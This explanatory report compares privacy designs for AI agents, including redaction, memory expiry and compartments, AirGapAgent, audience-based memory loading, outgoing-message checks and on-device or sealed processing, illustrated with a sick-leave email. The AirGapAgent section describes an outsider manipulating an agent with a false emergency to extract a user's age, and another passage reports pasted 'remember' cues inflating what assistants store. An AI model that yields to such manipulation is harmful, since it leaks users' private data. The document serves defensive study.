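Replacing private details with false ones can do more harm than removing them. For tasks, replacing health information with false information scored 14.04 points worse than removing it. If software changed "depression" to "flu" in an email, it would keep the depression private but might make the email untrue. In personal conversations, replacing details scored slightly better than removing them, by 1.64 points.

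Liu and colleagues also built a filter that uses a small model on the user's device. The filter removes or replaces sensitive statements, sends the rest to a larger remote model, and puts the withheld details back into the answer. In a test on 200 prompts, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still got through in the stricter mode. The small model recognised only 72.7% of such statements. Different statements can also reveal the same information, so deleting "depression" achieves little if "my psychiatrist" stays in the next sentence.

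The Attribution Shield, which Dash and colleagues built after studying ChatGPT's memory, instead helps users reword what they ask. A model predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if that looks sensitive, and suggests a version that is less about them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The paper reports that more than 94% of the reworded queries prevented attribution to the user, based on a test of about 36 queries. The researchers showed GPT-4o each original query with its reworded version and asked which attributed less to the user. GPT-4o chose the reworded query in 94.4% of comparisons (about 34 of 36) for one version of the tool, and in all of them for the other. With so few queries, the true rate for the first version could be around 80%. A reworded query could also attribute less to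 the user but still attribute something, and the test did not check whether ChatGPT would save a memory from it. Human reviewers judged that the rewording preserved usefulness in 87% to 91% of cases.

Rewording a personal request as a general question suits people who want information. The employee could ask how people usually request sick leave and reveal very little, but would then have to write and send the email without help. An agent that sends the email needs the employee's name and dates of absence. Someone who confides for support also loses a lot by asking only a general question.

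### What the agent keeps

The simplest limit on storage is a session that leaves no memory, such as the temporary chats that several companies offer. Deletion was unreliable in Jarin and colleagues' tests, so not storing a fact looks safer than trying to delete it later. But an agent's work often outlasts the conversation. If the agent keeps no record of the request after the employee closes the app, it can't deal with the manager's reply. A better rule would be to keep the dates until the employee is back at work and then delete them.

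Expiry dates could do this automatically, and they also limit how much accumulates. If someone confides four sensitive things a month, an agent that keeps everything will have 96 of them after two years, while one that deletes each after a month will have about four. Shorter memory was also associated with fewer violations in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' simulated offices. But facts that stay true, such as a nut allergy, should not expire, so someone has to decide how long to keep each kind of fact.

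Separate memory compartments would let an agent treat health differently from writing style. Zaman and Hoque propose letting users block memory for health, finances and precise location while allowing it for everyday preferences. They also propose a notice when the system saves something, such as "Saved to health context: Hypertension", with buttons to undo or edit it. A message could also carry a "do not store" flag. They have not tested these proposals, though Claude's default of leaving health out of memory works on a similar principle. A compartment could also keep health information but open only for tasks that concern health. That would suit someone with recurring depression better than an agent that did not retain it.

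Compartments depend on the software recognising what belongs in them, and it may not recognise a weekly calendar appointment as health information. Pasted text, such as an old email that a user wants summarised, can also cause a system to store information the user didn't ask it to keep. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in documents containing cues such as "remember", the share of facts that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Claude stored none of the identifiers, such as phone numbers, during ordinary conversations, but stored half of them after the documents were pasted in.

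### Giving the agent only what the task needs

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) is an early design for limiting the data an agent can access. It is meant to protect against outsiders who trick an agent by changing the apparent context. In the paper's example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other side announces an alien invasion and says that the agent must reveal the user's age to save the Earth.

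AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first sees the user's task and all the user's data, but nothing from the outsider, and selects the facts that the task needs. The second talks to the outsider and has only those facts. If the outsider asks for something else, the agent can put the request to the user. These are the results for two of the models, on the simpler tasks:

| Model and design | Necessary facts shared | Private facts protected, ordinary questions | Private facts protected, under attack |
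|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra with all the data | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra in AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 with all the data | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 in AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |

The design reduced Gemini Ultra's usefulness by about ten percentage points and GPT-4's by less than one. Both models are long out of date, and the story about aliens might not work on a current one. But the design protects data mainly by withholding it from the second model, so the protection should depend less on how easily that model can be tricked. The second model can still infer some withheld information, such as a person's gender from their name.

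The first model needs a specific description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues described only a general area, such as health care or recommendations, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even against ordinary questions. It fell to 50% for film recommendations but stayed at 100% for a doctor's appointment. An agent given an open-ended purpose, such as "help with work", has little basis for leaving anything out.

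The test also used 20 invented users, each with 26 labelled facts. Messages in a mailbox have no such labels, so an agent may have to open several to find the one it needs. *PrivacySkills* (2026) therefore tests whether agents avoid opening personal data unnecessarily, as well as whether they leak it afterwards. An agent that reads a letter from the therapist while looking for the manager's address has taken in too much, even if it never mentions the letter.

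### Checking the audience before loading memory

In *Authorization Before Context* (August 2026), Sibo Liu proposed deciding which memories an agent may load based on who can see the conversation. Each memory has an audience: the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The software loads the memory only if everyone who can see the current conversation was in that audience.

If the employee mentions the depression to the agent in private, the audience for that memory is the employee alone. In a later group chat that includes the manager, the software withholds the memory from the model because the manager is not in that audience. The memory is available again when the employee is alone with the agent. If the software can't tell who is present, it loads only public information.

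No forbidden fact entered the model's context in any of 79 invented scenarios. This is expected, because the rule is a fixed membership test that does not rely on a model's judgement. The scenarios show that the software applied the rule correctly, but not how well the rule would suit real conversations.

The rule is based only on who was present, so it blocks harmless facts as well as sensitive ones. If the employee told the agent in private about being away until Thursday, the agent couldn't recall that in a chat with the manager. If two colleagues had each heard about the depression in separate conversations, the agent still couldn't mention it in a chat with both. Sibo Liu accepts this overblocking because leaks would again be a risk if the software could judge what each person already knows. Summaries drawn from many conversations have no single audience, so the software shares them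 only with the user. Presumably, an agent couldn't use a background profile like ChatGPT's in any shared conversation.

The proposal does not address the safety of actions such as sending the sick-leave email. The employee asks for the email in a private chat, so the agent loads its memory with only the employee present, then writes to someone else. To cover such actions, the software would have to count the recipient as a viewer before it loaded any memories. Agents often learn who the recipient is partway through a task, so the software might need to start a fresh model call, without the private memories, to write the email.

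### Checking outgoing messages

A check made just before a message is sent can examine both the recipient and the exact text. It can catch something the user said in the request itself, which a check on memory would miss. *ToolMinimize* (2026) proposes auditing an agent's tool calls and rewriting them to expose less. In the sick-leave email, a check like this would delete the clause about depression and leave the dates.

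Sibo Liu objects that the model has already read the fact by this stage, and editing the message can't undo that. An email that never names the illness may still hint at it by sounding oddly apologetic or urgent, as some routine messages in Huang and colleagues' work did.

Training for contextual integrity aims to improve the model's judgement. A developer could reward a model for including what the recipient needs and penalise it for including what the norms of the setting exclude. Goel and colleagues' experiments suggest that training can preserve or damage such habits. But training only makes mistakes less likely. Bagdasarian and colleagues argue that outsiders can still manipulate trained models, so they withheld the data instead. Instructions can help too, as Kaneko and colleagues showed by telling agents not to bring up personal attributes. Training and instructions are most useful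 for judgements that fixed rules handle badly, such as how much detail to give a worried manager.

### Keeping data from the provider

The limits on memory and outgoing messages still let the company that runs the agent receive what the user types. If the model runs on the user's own phone or computer, the company need not receive it. Zaman and Hoque suggest doing this for health questions. The company would then have no transcript to train on or hand to a court, although a copy might remain on the device. But a model that runs on the device is smaller and usually less capable.

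Filtering can also happen on the user's device. Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, and many of them send everything on it to a remote server, including private notifications and login codes. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that scores each part of the screen for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, then removes what is both sensitive and unnecessary before anything leaves the device. In tests on web pages, the filter substantially reduced leakage and kept the information and controls the agent needed. Removing too much can stop the agent from completing its task, for example if it can't see the "send" button in an email program.

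Sealed processing runs a large model on a server, inside hardware designed to stop the operator from reading its contents. The user's device first checks cryptographic evidence of which software is running, then encrypts the message so that only that software can open it. Users get a stronger model than a phone can run, but they have to trust the hardware and whoever inspects the software. A company that can't read conversations also can't have staff review them for threats to other people, which removes a protection for potential victims. Sealed processing is a technical limit on what the company can read, unlike Christakis's "Sealed Mode", which would be a set of rules for the company.

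Neither kind of processing controls what the agent does next. An agent running entirely on the employee's phone could still email the diagnosis to the manager.

### Why random answers protect a survey but not an assistant

Survey researchers can use randomised response to ask about a sensitive trait without learning for certain who has it. Each person tosses a coin in private, and the interviewer hears only their answer. If the coin lands heads, the person answers truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads or no for tails.

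Suppose 35% of people say yes, and let p be the true share with the trait. Half answer truthfully, which contributes p/2. The other half answer by coin toss, which contributes ½ × ½ = ¼. So:

p/2 + 0.25 = 0.35, which gives p = 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.20.

With 1,000 respondents, the expected numbers are:

| | Say yes | Say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Do not have it | 200 | 600 | 800 |
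| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

A person who said yes has the trait with probability 150/350, or about 43%, up from 20% before the answer. A yes therefore reveals something, but the person can still plausibly attribute it to the coin. Researchers can estimate how common the trait is because the random answers follow a known pattern that they can subtract. The randomness makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the standard error is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had answered directly and truthfully. Matching that precision would take nearly six times as many people.

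An assistant has one user and needs that user's true answer. Under this scheme, a quarter of answers are false, so an agent that used them to plan meals would miss a quarter of the people with a nut allergy. Repeating the question with new coin tosses would eventually reveal the truth, because someone with the allergy would say yes 75% of the time and someone without it 25%, but this would also remove the protection. Bagdasarian and colleagues make the same objection to privacy methods that always add noise to a user's data, whatever the context. Randomised response could still help a company count how many of its users ask about depression, since the company doesn't need to know which users do.

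### The sick-leave email under a combined design

Suppose a company combined several of these measures. The employee's request might then go as follows:

1. The employee types the request and mentions the depressive episode. The message goes to a model in sealed processing, with nothing redacted, so the employee can explain things in their own words.
2. The software takes the task to be a request for leave on certain dates. It gives the agent the manager's address and recent messages about leave, but not the therapist's appointments or the friend's email.
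3. A separate model call writes the email. It receives the recipient, the dates and the request for leave, but not the employee's reason. The software counts the manager as a viewer, so no older memory about health loads either.
4. A check on the outgoing message looks for anything the manager doesn't need.
5. The agent keeps the dates until the employee returns. The depression enters memory only if the employee wants it to, in a compartment that opens when the employee is alone with the agent.

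The third step protects the employee most, because the model that writes to the manager never receives any information about the depression. This step relies on software to separate the reason from the request, and the software could make mistakes. When it is unclear whether the reason is meant for the manager, the agent has to ask the employee.

The manager may also write back to ask what is wrong. The model handling the reply doesn't have that information, so it has to ask the employee, who can then decide what to disclose. If the employer wants a doctor's note and the note includes the diagnosis, careful wording in the email won't hide it. The employee would need to ask the doctor for a less specific note.

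### Candour and usefulness

Limiting what an agent keeps and passes on preserves more of the value of candour than filtering what the employee tells it. A redaction tool can remove a detail that the agent needs to give good help. The employee can tell an agent everything if the agent then gives the manager only the dates. Redaction before sending makes more sense when the user doesn't trust the provider, or when the detail is irrelevant to the task. Once a fact has been disclosed, withholding it from the model that writes the message gives firmer protection than instructing a model that has the fact not to reveal it. Storage limits matter most for later tasks that nobody has foreseen.

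A reasonable objection is that minimisation makes agents less useful. The measured loss varies from almost nothing to about ten percentage points in AirGapAgent, and Liu and colleagues' tests found no loss from removing health information from tasks. But these tests scored how well the model met a known goal, so they can't measure the benefit of unrequested suggestions. An agent that knew about both the employee's depression and the project calendar might notice that a major deadline falls two days after the employee's return, and offer to move it. If the agent saw only the sick-leave email, it would not make this offer, and the employee would not know they had missed it.

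The employee can get much of this help by giving the agent a wider task. If they ask it to keep their workload manageable while they recover, the illness becomes relevant to that task, and the agent may need to remember it for several weeks. The agent could also offer this once, when the employee first mentions being ill. It would still miss some useful connections, which is a real drawback, and people who want that extra help should be able to choose broader memory. Broader memory is a poor default, though, because users can ask a forgetful agent to remember more but can't make a manager forget having read about their depression.
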